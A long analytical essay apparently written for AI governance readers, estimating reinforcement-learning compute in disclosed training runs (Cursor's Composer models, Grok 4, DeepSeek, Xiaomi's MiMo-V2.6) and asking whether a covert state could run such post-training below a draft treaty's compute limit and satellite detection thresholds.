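In February 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* stated that the company had scaled RL twentyfold on the same pretrained model as Composer 1, and that post-training had used more compute than the base model's pretraining. The compute comparison covers post-training as a whole, though people sometimes repeat it as a claim about RL. Cursor didn't name the base model in the announcement, so the comparison can't be converted into FLOP.

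*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, identifies Composer 2's base model as Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Cursor first continued pretraining on a large collection that was mostly code, then ran RL on software tasks. Moonshot confirmed the arrangement in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces.

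On 20 March, Lee Robinson of Cursor wrote on X that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the compute used for the final model, and Cursor's own training for the rest (quoted on a vendor's blog, Digital Applied, 2026). Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same base two months later. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that 85 per cent of that model's compute went to additional training and RL.

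Both figures give Cursor's training as a share of total compute. A three-quarters share is three times the compute used to pretrain the base model, and an 85 per cent share is 5.7 times. Neither ratio measures RL alone, because Cursor has not separated RL from continued pretraining. This matters less for a treaty like the MIRI draft, which counts both as post-training.

These ratios give a rough estimate of Cursor's own training compute in FLOP. Pretraining takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. Digital Applied gives 15.5 trillion pretraining tokens for Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5. With 32 billion active parameters, that comes to 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Cursor's own training would then be about 9 × 10^24 FLOP for Composer 2 and 1.7 × 10^25 for Composer 2.5, or 90 and 170 times the MIRI draft's limit on post-training.

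This estimate may be too low, since K2.5 may have had more pretraining than K2. "About a quarter" is also a rounded figure from a social media post, and a true value between 20 and 30 per cent would put the estimate for Composer 2 anywhere from 7 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25. Cursor had a motive to stress its own contribution, because Robinson's post appeared on the day Moonshot was responding to reports that Composer 2 was built on a Chinese model, so if the figure is wrong, it probably credits Cursor with too much. The estimate would still have to be too high by a factor of 90 for the run to fall within the treaty limit.

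The extra training mostly improved performance on the work Cursor had trained the model to do. On Cursor's own benchmark, built from its engineers' coding sessions, the score rose from 36.0 for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3 for Composer 2. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public bug-fixing test, Composer 2 scored 73.7. Cursor measured Kimi K2.5 at 65.1 on the same test, while Moonshot reported 73.0, so the improvement is either moderate or negligible, depending on which baseline is used.

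Even so, Cursor described itself as "bottlenecked by compute" when it announced a partnership with SpaceX in 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* announces a much larger next model, trained from scratch instead of from an open base, with ten times more total compute. If the baseline is Composer 2.5, which used 2 × 10^25 FLOP by the same arithmetic, the new model would take about 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

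### Why the shares are hard to compare

The developers have counted different things. xAI referred to RL, DeepSeek and Cursor referred to post-training, and Robinson's "our training" includes continued pretraining. They also used different denominators, and a company that starts from someone else's model has to rely on the original developer's account of the pretraining.

RL uses a smaller share of its chips' peak speed than pretraining does, so its compute relative to pretraining is lower when measured in FLOP than in GPU-hours. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining ran at about 32 per cent of its chips' 16-bit peak speed, judging by its total FLOP and GPU-hours. If RL runs at 12.5 per cent, a budget equal to 10 per cent of pretraining's GPU-hours is only about 4 per cent of its FLOP. The 266,000 GPU-hours for V3.2 would then amount to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, rather than the 3 × 10^23 estimated by taking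 a tenth of V3's pretraining compute.

Estimates of RL compute can depend heavily on how chip-hours are converted to FLOP. Nvidia reported 140,000 H100-hours of RL for Llama-Nemotron Ultra. Epoch AI assumes 30 per cent utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic, and gets 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 12.5 per cent utilisation, the result is 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Nvidia generated the rollouts with 8-bit numbers, which could raise the figure again. The run is therefore above or below the MIRI draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP depending on the assumed utilisation, and a treaty with such a limit would need to specify the counting method in its text.

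A low share can also mean that most of the RL compute was spent on another model. Llama-Nemotron Ultra was trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs before its own RL, which used less than 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining the original base model. The figures also leave out experiments. Epoch AI points out that developers may run many trials to find suitable problems and methods, and that even the relatively open companies don't publish how much compute these trials use.

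GPU-hours are the most convenient unit for detection. An analyst can divide them by the 2,160 hours in 90 days to get the number of chips a 90-day run would need, without knowing utilisation.

### Epoch AI's forecast, and how far it can be checked

In May 2025, Epoch AI analyzed how long RL compute could keep growing at the pace of the jump from o1 to o3. If RL compute grows tenfold every three to five months while the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, RL must soon use as much compute as the largest runs use in total. After that, it can grow no faster than they do. Epoch AI concluded that the two would probably converge by 2026 if the RL frontier was somewhere near DeepSeek-R1 at the time of the analysis and kept up this pace.

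R1's 6 × 10^23 FLOP is about 1/170 of 10^26, the lower bound for the largest runs of the time. Under these assumptions, and allowing for growth in those runs, RL would close the gap in eight months at the fast pace and fifteen at the slow one. R1 was released in January 2025, so the gap would close between September 2025 and April 2026. The forecast rests entirely on one observed jump at one company, and the analysis presents it as conditional.

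Claims from two developers give this pace some support. xAI claimed a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute in the summer of 2025, and Cursor claimed a twentyfold increase over a few months. Both were catching up from a small base, though, which is when fast growth is easiest.

It is much harder to establish whether RL compute has converged with the frontier. Taken literally, xAI's claim means that one developer got there in July 2025, earlier than forecast. DeepSeek's figure for V3.2 is compatible with an RL share of barely a tenth. Composer 2.5 has by far the highest ratio of the group, but its total of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP is well short of the largest runs of a year earlier, so it does not confirm a forecast about the frontier. No public compute estimate exists for the closed frontier models of 2026, such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, so the answer is unknown for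 the companies that the forecast was mainly about.

Some indirect evidence suggests that RL runs have become large undertakings. In the summer of 2026, after a security incident involving its agents, OpenAI paused part of its RL training and kept its largest planned frontier RL run on hold until 28 August. To postpone that run separately, OpenAI must have planned it separately, with its own start date and presumably its own allocation of chips. Two years earlier, RL was a minor final stage of training a model. OpenAI did not disclose the size of the run, so the episode is evidence of how the company organises its training but gives little indication of how many FLOP it uses. Separate runs would make treaty verification slightly easier, since inspectors could more easily ask a developer to declare a distinct run than a stream of small updates.

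### A rising share with a smaller total

Epoch AI has also estimated that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. This is compatible with the rapid growth of RL during that period.

Suppose a developer pretrains one model with 100 units of compute and adds 2 units of RL, for a total of 102. It then pretrains a smaller model with 30 units and adds 30 units of RL, for a total of 60. RL compute has risen from 2 to 100 per cent of pretraining compute, while total compute has fallen. (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real ones.) A developer might well choose the second plan, because each rollout takes less compute on a smaller model, so the same amount of compute produces more of them.

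In the example, RL compute grew fifteenfold even though total compute fell. A covert violator who started from an existing base model would have to reproduce only the RL.

### From disclosures to chips

The table below applies the 90-day rule to each case, assuming H100s at 12.5 per cent utilisation. The last two columns are calculated rather than reported by the developers. For V3.2, the number of chips is calculated directly from GPU-hours.

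| Model | What the developer disclosed | Compared with | Implied compute after pretraining | H100s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Tenfold increase (remark, and a chart without a labelled scale) | o1, amount unpublished | 6 × 10^24 FLOP, if o1 matched DeepSeek-R1 | 6,200 |
| Grok 4 | "Pretraining scale" (remark) | Its own pretraining, amount unpublished | 1 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, if meant literally | 100,000 to 310,000 |
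| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Above 10 per cent (number) | Pretraining cost | Above 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP | Above 123 |
| Composer 2 | About three quarters (rounded number) | Total including the base model | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 9,300 |
| Composer 2.5 | 85 per cent (number, reported by The Decoder) | Total including the base model | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 17,500 |

Among frontier models, Grok 4 has the best-documented RL compute, mainly because xAI named the cluster it used, Colossus. A state that wanted to repeat Grok 4's RL in 90 days would need 10 to 31 times as many chips as the detection limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus draws about 300 megawatts (MW), according to SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 first gigawatt datacenter*, and could not pass for an ordinary commercial building. If violators had to train the way xAI does, growing RL compute would already have made them detectable.

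At the other end, DeepSeek-V3.2's disclosed minimum would take only 123 chips but would still exceed the MIRI draft's post-training limit. The true budget could be several times higher and still be far below what satellites can detect.

Composer is the hardest case for inspectors and probably the most relevant, because Cursor did roughly what a violator would do. The estimates put Composer 2 just under the detection limit and Composer 2.5 somewhat over it, but both differences are well within the margin of error. Both estimates are likely too high, because they apply RL's low utilisation to all of Cursor's training, including the continued pretraining. Cursor was also in a hurry to sell a product. A state that instead spread Composer 2's training over a full year would need about 2,300 H100s drawing about 2.3 MW, which is less than the 3.2 MW data centre missed by the satellite classifier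 behind the detection limit.

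## Why reinforcement learning uses so much compute and what more of it buys

How far a violator could undercut leading developers' budgets for reinforcement learning depends on where the compute goes and how quickly its returns shrink.

### One step of reinforcement learning

An RL run repeats the same step thousands of times. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) describes a typical set-up for a model with 8 billion parameters. The training program picks 48 mathematics problems from a collection of about 53,000, and the model attempts each one 16 times, producing 768 rollouts. Each rollout can contain up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 tokens of solution. Software checks the final answers and gives each rollout a reward of 1 or 0. The training program then adjusts the model's weights and moves on to the next batch.

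The adjustment depends on how a rollout compares with other attempts at the same problem. In GRPO, a widely used method that DeepSeek introduced, each rollout gets a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward for that problem) / standard deviation of those rewards

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The program makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, although generating them took as much compute.

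Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, count the arithmetic for a model with N active parameters. Generating a token takes about 2N FLOP, and using it to update the weights takes 6N. Many recipes use another 2N to run a frozen copy of the model over each rollout, which helps stop the trained model from drifting too far. The total is 8N to 10N per token, at most two-thirds more than the 6N used in pretraining, so a large RL budget mostly reflects a large number of tokens.

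For a model with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters, a rollout of 10,000 tokens takes about 3 × 10^15 FLOP at 8N per token. The MIRI draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP would allow about 34 million such rollouts. Checking a mathematical answer takes almost no compute, but some tasks need a second model as the judge. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) includes the judge's compute in the RL budget, but the estimate above of 8N to 10N per token does not.

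### Why the chips run far below their peak

Generation accounts for a fifth to a quarter of the arithmetic, but it often takes most of the time. To produce one token, a chip has to read every active weight from memory. An H100 needs about 5 milliseconds to read the 16 gigabytes of weights in an 8-billion-parameter model, but less than 0.02 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. A chip that worked on one rollout at a time would therefore spend more than 99 per cent of its time waiting for memory. Pretraining avoids this problem because the whole text already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights.

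Developers recover some of the lost speed by generating many rollouts at once on each chip. By the same arithmetic, an H100 would need to generate about 300 rollouts at once from the 8-billion-parameter model to use its full computing capacity. But the chip also has to store and reread a record of the earlier tokens in each rollout. This record grows with the rollout, so the chip can fit fewer long rollouts at a time.

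Chips also lose time waiting for each other. Khatri and colleagues assign some chips to generate rollouts and others to update the weights. In the older arrangement they tested, the generators complete a large batch before the trainers work through it, so a few very long rollouts can delay the whole process. In the newer one, the generators run continuously and switch to the latest weights even in the middle of a rollout, while the trainers pause only if they get eight updates ahead. Both arrangements led to about the same final performance, but the newer one used much less compute to reach it because fewer chips sat idle. A violator could copy this published method, so inspectors may be too optimistic if they assume utilisation at the low end of Epoch AI's 5 to 20 per cent range.

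Utilisation can be lower still for very small models. Shen and colleagues report that 2,000 RL steps on a 50-million-parameter model took about 160 hours on one Nvidia H200, a chip with the same peak speed as the H100. Based on their settings, the run used at most about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly 1 per cent of what the chip could have done in that time. Large models make better use of the hardware, but the example shows that a run can use far fewer FLOP than its chip-hours suggest.

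### How little a long rollout teaches

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues that RL is inefficient for a more basic reason. His essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much information each stage of training gives a model to learn from.

In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token it predicts. Identifying one token out of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A partly trained model can already predict much of this, so Ord estimates that it gains at most about 3 bits per token for most of the run.

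In RL with pass-or-fail scoring, the model gets at most one bit of information from an entire rollout. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable rollout length for reasoning models of o1's generation, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. Pretraining offers about 30,000 times more information per token. Long software tasks can take a million tokens per attempt, which raises the ratio to about 3 million.

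A rollout's pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit of information. If a model succeeds with probability p, the result provides −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, which equals 1 only when p is one half. At a 90 per cent success rate it provides 0.47 bits, and at 99 per cent 0.08. Making a fairly good model extremely reliable therefore takes a lot of compute, because nearly every rollout confirms what the model could already do.

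Ord warns against reading too much into these ratios. They compare upper limits on learning, and a model may learn much less than the limit in either stage. Developers can also give partial credit, which carries more than one bit. Some bits are more useful than others. Knowing whether a program works, for example, helps more than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Ord's best guess is that RL has still worked so well because it teaches narrow skills in great depth, while pretraining teaches a little of nearly everything. That narrowness is hardly a drawback for a state that wants only one skill.

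Task length matters more to a violator. At a million tokens per rollout, 10^23 FLOP is enough for only about 340,000 rollouts of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. In batches of 768, that is around 440 steps, compared with 7,400 in the longest run by Khatri and colleagues. A state could do a lot to improve a model's mathematics within the MIRI limit, but it might have to go far beyond the limit to train an agent that can work alone for days.

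### Ord's estimate of the returns, and Epoch AI's reply

*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) estimates the benefit of extra RL compute from two charts that OpenAI published of o1's scores on the AIME mathematics competition. The score rose from about 20 to 80 per cent when OpenAI let the model use 100 times more compute on each answer, known as inference compute, and from about 33 to 66 per cent when OpenAI used 100 times more RL compute. In both charts, each tenfold increase in compute added roughly the same number of percentage points, with RL compute adding about half as many as inference compute.

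Ord concludes that raising a score from 20 to 80 per cent would take, in round numbers, about 10,000 times more RL compute. The scores he reads from the o1 chart imply about 4,300 times more. Those from a later chart, on which the score rises from 26 to 88 per cent over a ten-thousandfold increase in compute, imply about 7,400 times more.

Ord estimates that using ten times more RL compute improves performance about as much as using three times more inference compute. Each jump between GPT generations has taken about 100 times more pretraining compute, which earlier research equated with 1,000 times more inference compute. Matching one of these jumps through RL alone would therefore take around a million times more RL compute.

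Growth on this scale was affordable only while RL was a tiny part of the total training cost. If RL adds 1 per cent to the cost of pretraining, ten times as much RL adds 10 per cent. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. In the web version of October 2025, Ord expected one more tenfold increase before further scaling became expensive. In the preprint he wrote in November, he allowed for a hundredfold increase.

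If this is right, the last part of a frontier developer's RL compute improves performance rather little. A violating state could use a hundredth as much RL compute as the developer and recover the lost performance by giving the model ten times as much inference per answer. A hundredth of the RL compute that xAI's claims imply for Grok 4 would take 1,000 to 3,100 H100s for 90 days, well below the detection limit of 10,000. But the state would need more chips whenever it used the model, so it would save the most compute if it had a few important questions to answer rather than millions of users to serve.

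Epoch AI replied to Ord in February 2026. It agrees that inference is often a more efficient way than RL to improve results on tasks that a model can already solve with enough attempts or thinking time. But RL also lets models solve some tasks that no amount of inference alone would solve, and for those a violator can't replace RL with inference.

Epoch AI objects mainly that the data on RL scaling are limited. Ord estimated his slopes from a few points on charts from which OpenAI had removed the compute figures. The preprint includes a version of the o1 chart that labels relative compute and confirms the hundredfold range, which addresses part of the objection, but its evidence still comes mostly from one company and one mathematics competition. Ord also compares o3 with GPT-5 and finds the improvement he would expect from ten times more RL, but OpenAI has not said how much RL it used to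 train GPT-5.

Epoch AI also thinks RL has probably become more efficient since o1 and o3. OpenAI had little reason to save compute while RL used so little of it, and developers have since found better methods and training tasks. Epoch AI cites experiments by Khatri and colleagues as an example, in which the best recipe improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO. If the slope of Ord's line doubled, each tenfold increase in compute would add twice as many points, so the same gain would take a 100-fold increase instead of his 10,000-fold one. The experiments used much less compute than o3, so they show that methods can matter this much, but not that OpenAI's methods have improved by the same amount.

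Neither position is very encouraging for inspectors. Better methods let a violator reach a given level of capability with a smaller site, while poor returns mean that it loses little by stopping training early. Ord's estimate helps inspectors only if the violator insists on matching the frontier without using extra inference.

### A curve with a ceiling

A straight line on a logarithmic chart can't continue forever, because no model can score above 100 per cent. Khatri and colleagues instead fit an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate on problems it has not trained on:

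R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the RL compute used so far and R(C) is the success rate at that point. R₀ is the success rate before RL, and A is the rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B determines how suddenly that gain happens. The curve describes one base model trained on one collection of problems, and changing either gives a new curve.

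The table shows how much of the possible gain a run achieves, calculated from the formula. In runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, the best recipe had a B of about 2.

| Compute used | Share of the gain if B = 1 | Share of the gain if B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of C_mid | 9% | 1% |
| One-third of C_mid | 25% | 10% |
| C_mid | 50% | 50% |
| 3 × C_mid | 75% | 90% |
| 10 × C_mid | 91% | 99% |

With B at 2, nearly all the improvement comes within a narrow range of compute. A violator who stops at three times C_mid gets 90 per cent of the run's maximum improvement, and more than tripling the compute from there adds only 9 points.

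The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. Its longest run trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. Assuming 12.5 per cent utilisation and counting each chip as 2.5 H100s, that is about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, almost exactly the MIRI draft's post-training limit. A state could repeat that run in 90 days with 46 of these chips.

Khatri and colleagues give the same number of GPU-hours for R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, but on slower H800s. That comes to about 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP at 12.5 per cent utilisation. R1 had further training, but Epoch AI's estimate of 6 × 10^23 FLOP for its RL now looks high, as does any estimate for o3 based on that figure.

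The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of their longest run and predicted the other 50,000, and the later results followed the prediction closely. They also trained Llama 4 Scout, a larger Meta model with 17 billion active parameters, and a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours predicted its performance up to 45,000 hours. Three repetitions of a smaller run suggested an error of about 0.02 in the curve's ceiling. These predictions are good, but each extends an existing run by a factor of two or three. Nobody has shown that results from a run of 10^23 FLOP can predict those from a run of 10^25 FLOP.

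The experiments also show how much a developer can gain from better methods alone. In one early comparison, using 32-bit numbers for the calculation in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. According to the fitted curve, no amount of extra compute could have achieved that with the old setting. The change mattered much less for the 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place, but a violator can adopt the whole published recipe.

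Other ways of raising the ceiling do take compute. Allowing rollouts of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but led to a higher final score, and larger batches had a similar effect. This helps explain why frontier developers keep increasing their RL budgets even though each run levels off. They can change the model, the tasks or the length of the rollouts so that the next run levels off at a higher score.

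### How to divide the rollouts

A developer with a fixed budget still has to decide how to spend it. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, measure the budget in rollouts and divide it into three factors:

total rollouts = problems per batch × rollouts per problem × number of updates

The researchers used about 120,000 H200-hours to test different combinations on three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. As compute grew, it became best to make more attempts at each problem, up to a point. On problems that the base model already solved 30 to 60 per cent of the time, the best number of attempts levelled off at around 512, and 2,048 brought no further improvement. On problems that it solved at most about 6 per cent of the time, the best number levelled off sooner, because many of the extra attempts went to problems that the model never solved.

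The additional attempts mostly made the model more consistent on the easier problems, and on the harder ones they increased the number it could solve at least once. They also reduced interference, in which learning to solve one problem makes the model worse at another. On the easier set, varying the number of problems in each batch changed the score by 1.9 per cent, compared with 9.2 per cent for varying the number of attempts.

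A large compute budget is of little use without enough training problems. When Cheng and colleagues cut the training set from 6,000 problems to 500, the best number of attempts fell from 512 to 256, and using more than that made the model worse on new problems. A state with a big hidden cluster but few good training tasks would soon run into this limit. The numbers varied with the model and the problems, but a violator could still easily use the pattern to avoid wasting compute.

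### How pretraining changes the returns

Most research on RL scaling starts from a finished base model. Shen and colleagues also varied the pretraining. Doing this with ordinary language models would be extremely expensive, so they used chess, where every move has a short written form and software can check a solution exactly.

The researchers pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on human chess games from the website Lichess. They then fine-tuned the models on written-out sequences of possible moves, a simple form of reasoning, and afterward trained them with RL on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward of 1 only if it found every move in the solution. The main analysis covers 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, with models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters.

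The results fit a joint law for the two stages:

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is the model's prediction error after pretraining, N is its number of parameters, and T is the number of tokens it was pretrained on. C_RL is the RL compute, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount, 10^20 FLOP. The score the model reaches with that much RL is f(L), and the slope g is the number of points it gains from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Better pretraining raises both, since f is higher when L is lower, and g increases with T and, more weakly, with N.

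The law is a local approximation to the S-shaped curve, valid only before a model gets close to its ceiling. When the researchers left out one run at a time and predicted its score from the others, the typical error was about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they left out all the runs of one model size, the error was at most 0.017 for each of the three smaller sizes but 0.048 for the largest. Leaving out the largest size is the closest of these tests to predicting a bigger model than anyone has tried.

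Shen and colleagues then used the law to find the best way to split a compute budget between pretraining and RL. RL's best share of the total rises from about 20 per cent, at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model is the best choice, to 28 per cent, where a 680-million-parameter model is. Those amounts equal about 25 and 39 per cent of pretraining compute. The score hardly changes near the best split, so the exact percentages are less certain than the upward trend.

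In their summary of these results, however, the researchers write that RL "should scale proportionally with pretraining" as the budget grows. Taken literally, that would keep RL's share constant. Elsewhere they write that RL should take an increasingly large share, which matches the calculations, so they probably used "proportionally" loosely. The difference is also small in practice. If the total budget grew a hundredfold while the best share for RL rose from 20 to 28 per cent, RL compute would grow 140-fold and pretraining compute 90-fold.

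In the chess experiments, RL clearly improved the chance of solving a puzzle on the first attempt but did little for the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed. More pretraining often raised that second chance by more than RL did. A state that can check answers easily might therefore be able to skip some of the RL and let the model try repeatedly. Whether RL gives a model abilities that its base lacks is a separate dispute.

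### What a strong base model saves a violator

The best split of compute between pretraining and RL is useful to a developer who runs both stages, but a violator runs only RL and can choose the permitted base model that needs the least of it to reach its target.

Under the joint law, a small advantage in pretraining can save a great deal of RL compute, because RL has such poor returns. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 5 points to the score of either of two base models, and that one scores 5 points higher than the other after the same amount of RL. The stronger model then needs only a tenth of the RL compute to reach the same score. If it were 10 points ahead, it would need a hundredth.

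Khatri and colleagues found an effect of this kind in real language models. Llama 4 Scout passed the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance with a sixth of the RL compute. This reduced the compute needed from 100,000 GPU-hours to about 17,000, or from 46 chips running for 90 days to 8. The two models differ in design as well as size and pretraining, so the experiment does not show how much of the reduction came from pretraining alone.

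The largest model may not be the best choice. In the chess experiments, the amount of pretraining data affected the slope more than model size did. A fairly small model with an unusually long pretraining run could be an especially good choice, because its rollouts would take little compute and it would still have much of the benefit of a large amount of training compute. A treaty that classified open models only by parameter count would not account for this.

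Even a violator who followed the developer's best split of compute between pretraining and RL might stay hidden. If the chess percentages applied to DeepSeek-V3, the matching RL run would use 7.5 × 10^23 to 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. That would take about 780 to 1,200 H100s running for 90 days, roughly a tenth of the detection limit. This only illustrates the scale, because Shen and colleagues warn against using their percentages to make predictions about language models.

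However, RL works better on a stronger base, which gives a state that wants the best possible model more reason to keep training. Free pretraining reduces the compute needed to reach a fixed level, such as a certain ability to find software vulnerabilities, but not necessarily the compute a state will use if it aims to overtake a rival.

### How far the evidence reaches

The chess experiments used between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP of RL. A run at the MIRI draft's limit would use 1,000 times as much compute as the top of that range, and a run at the detection limit would use 100,000 times as much. The chess setup was also unusually simple, with a vocabulary of only 81 tokens and one correct solution to each puzzle.

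To test whether the pattern holds outside chess, Shen and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematical text and saved 14 versions of it at points between 10 and 200 billion tokens. The versions with more pretraining again improved faster during RL and scored higher after the same amount of it. This supports the claim that better pretraining makes a given amount of RL more effective, which is the claim that matters most to a violator. The experiment did not test whether the best RL share rises with the budget, because it used only one size of model.

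Khatri and colleagues come much closer to the scale of a real violation, with a run at about the treaty's limit. The detection limit is another hundred times higher, and the public evidence for that range consists mainly of OpenAI's charts, which omit absolute compute figures, and developers' claims about their own products. Nearly all the controlled experiments also use problems with short, checkable answers. No comparable public curve covers agents that work for hours on one task, where each rollout can use a hundred times more compute. A violator would be most likely to need a large site for training those agents' skills.

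## What low-cost post-training of open models achieves

In September 2026 the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi published the closest thing yet to a scaling curve for long agent tasks. TechNode's *Xiaomi livestreams MiMo-V2.6 reinforcement-learning runs* (2026) describes how the company trained two models with RL and streamed the running cost on a public dashboard. Xiaomi then released the weights. The results suggest that a few million dollars of RL can bring an open model close to the best closed ones on some tasks, using few enough chips to hide easily.

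### Xiaomi's thirty steps

The company's language-model team, LLM-Core Xiaomi, describes both runs in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 1.02 trillion parameters, with 42 billion active for each token, and MiMo-V2.6-Flash has 310 billion, with 15 billion active. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for Pro and $0.9 million for Flash. On DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, Pro's score rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during RL and Flash's from 48.7 to 65.7. In the final evaluation, Pro scored 71.9, against 74.0 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the best closed model in Xiaomi's comparison.

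Each run had 30 steps. In every step the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, producing about 25,000 rollouts of 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. Programming made up 68 per cent of the tasks, and the rest covered general tool use, visual design, cybersecurity and following instructions in context.

The tests for a programming task check only whether a solution works. For most of these tasks, Xiaomi therefore had a second AI agent compare the 16 attempts, give more credit to the cleaner solutions and take it away from attempts that had copied an answer. Grading took 12.7 per cent of Pro's RL budget, while generating rollouts and updating the weights took about 44 per cent each. In a smaller experiment with Flash, rollouts quickly grew longer without this grader and gains in the score were hard to sustain, whereas with the grader the score was still improving at step 52.

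Xiaomi also had to stop RL from overloading some parts of the model while leaving others almost unused. Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to 8 of 384 specialised sub-networks in a layer. When the researchers let RL change the router, the load on the busiest sub-network in the layer they monitored rose from 6 to 16 times the average within 20 steps, and 22 per cent of the sub-networks received almost no tokens. Freezing the router solved the problem. A violator could copy both remedies from the paper, and Xiaomi has released its training software and about 7,000 practice tasks.

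### From dollars to chips

Xiaomi's paper mentions "thousands of GPUs" but gives neither an exact number nor a rental price. An article on the Chinese-language news site 世界新聞網, *每小時成本超3萬美元 小米MiMo羅福莉直播大模型訓練過程*, reports that the dashboard showed Pro had cost $890,000 after 43 hours, or about $20,700 an hour. At that rate, $2.6 million pays for 5.2 days. This is consistent with an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, *罗福莉带小米登顶全球开源榜首！大规模RL立功，斩杀Grok 4.7* (2026), which reports that both runs finished in under six days and that Xiaomi used 4,000 GPUs.

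If all 4,000 chips worked on Pro, Xiaomi valued each at about $5.20 an hour, and the run took about 500,000 GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for its own models, the same money would buy 1.3 million GPU-hours. Over 90 days, the run would need about 230 chips at the higher price and 600 at the lower, or 2 to 6 per cent of the detection limit of 10,000. Xiaomi has not named the type of chip, but even 230 B200s would do the work of fewer than 600 H100s.

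Xiaomi's five-day schedule would be much riskier for a violator than spreading the work over three months. A cluster of 4,000 H100s draws about 4 MW, and the satellite classifier has not been tested between 3.2 and 10 MW. The lower rental price would imply more than 10,000 chips running at once, which is at the detection limit. Over three months, a state could do the same work in a building with the cooling of a shop or a small hospital.

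Each of Pro's 30 RL steps processed 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens. At 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, the steps took roughly 3 to 4 × 10^22 FLOP in total. Grading, discarded rollouts and the extra computation for long texts might double that. Even then, the RL alone would stay below the MIRI draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP, but within the monitored range.

An inspector who knew only the chip-hours would instead conclude that the run used twice the limit, since 500,000 H100-hours at the usual assumption of 12.5 per cent utilisation amount to 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The two estimates agree only if utilisation was about 2 to 4 per cent, which is below the range that Epoch AI assumes for RL. Long agent tasks may well be that inefficient, since chips often sit idle while a program runs. A violator can therefore need several hundred chips even for a run with a small FLOP count.

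Pro's pretraining on 30 trillion tokens took about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so on either count RL used only 0.4 to 3 per cent as much. Yet Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's model team, said the run was probably the largest single RL run among open models so far, according to 新智元. A developer can evidently get near the frontier in programming with far less than the RL "at pretraining scale" that xAI claimed for Grok 4.

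### What the $2.6 million did not buy

Xiaomi's previous model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, scored 19.0 on DeepSWE, while the new model scored 58.4 before RL began. If Xiaomi measured these scores and the new model's final score in a comparable way, about three-quarters of the improvement between the two generations came before RL. These gains came from mid-training (further ordinary training on examples of agents at work) and a short round of supervised fine-tuning.

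*MiMo-V2.6* gives no compute figure for these stages. Under the MIRI draft, they would count as post-training if someone applied them to a permitted base model, so the whole programme might exceed the limit even if the RL alone did not. The budget also excludes the nearly six months of research that TechNode reports.

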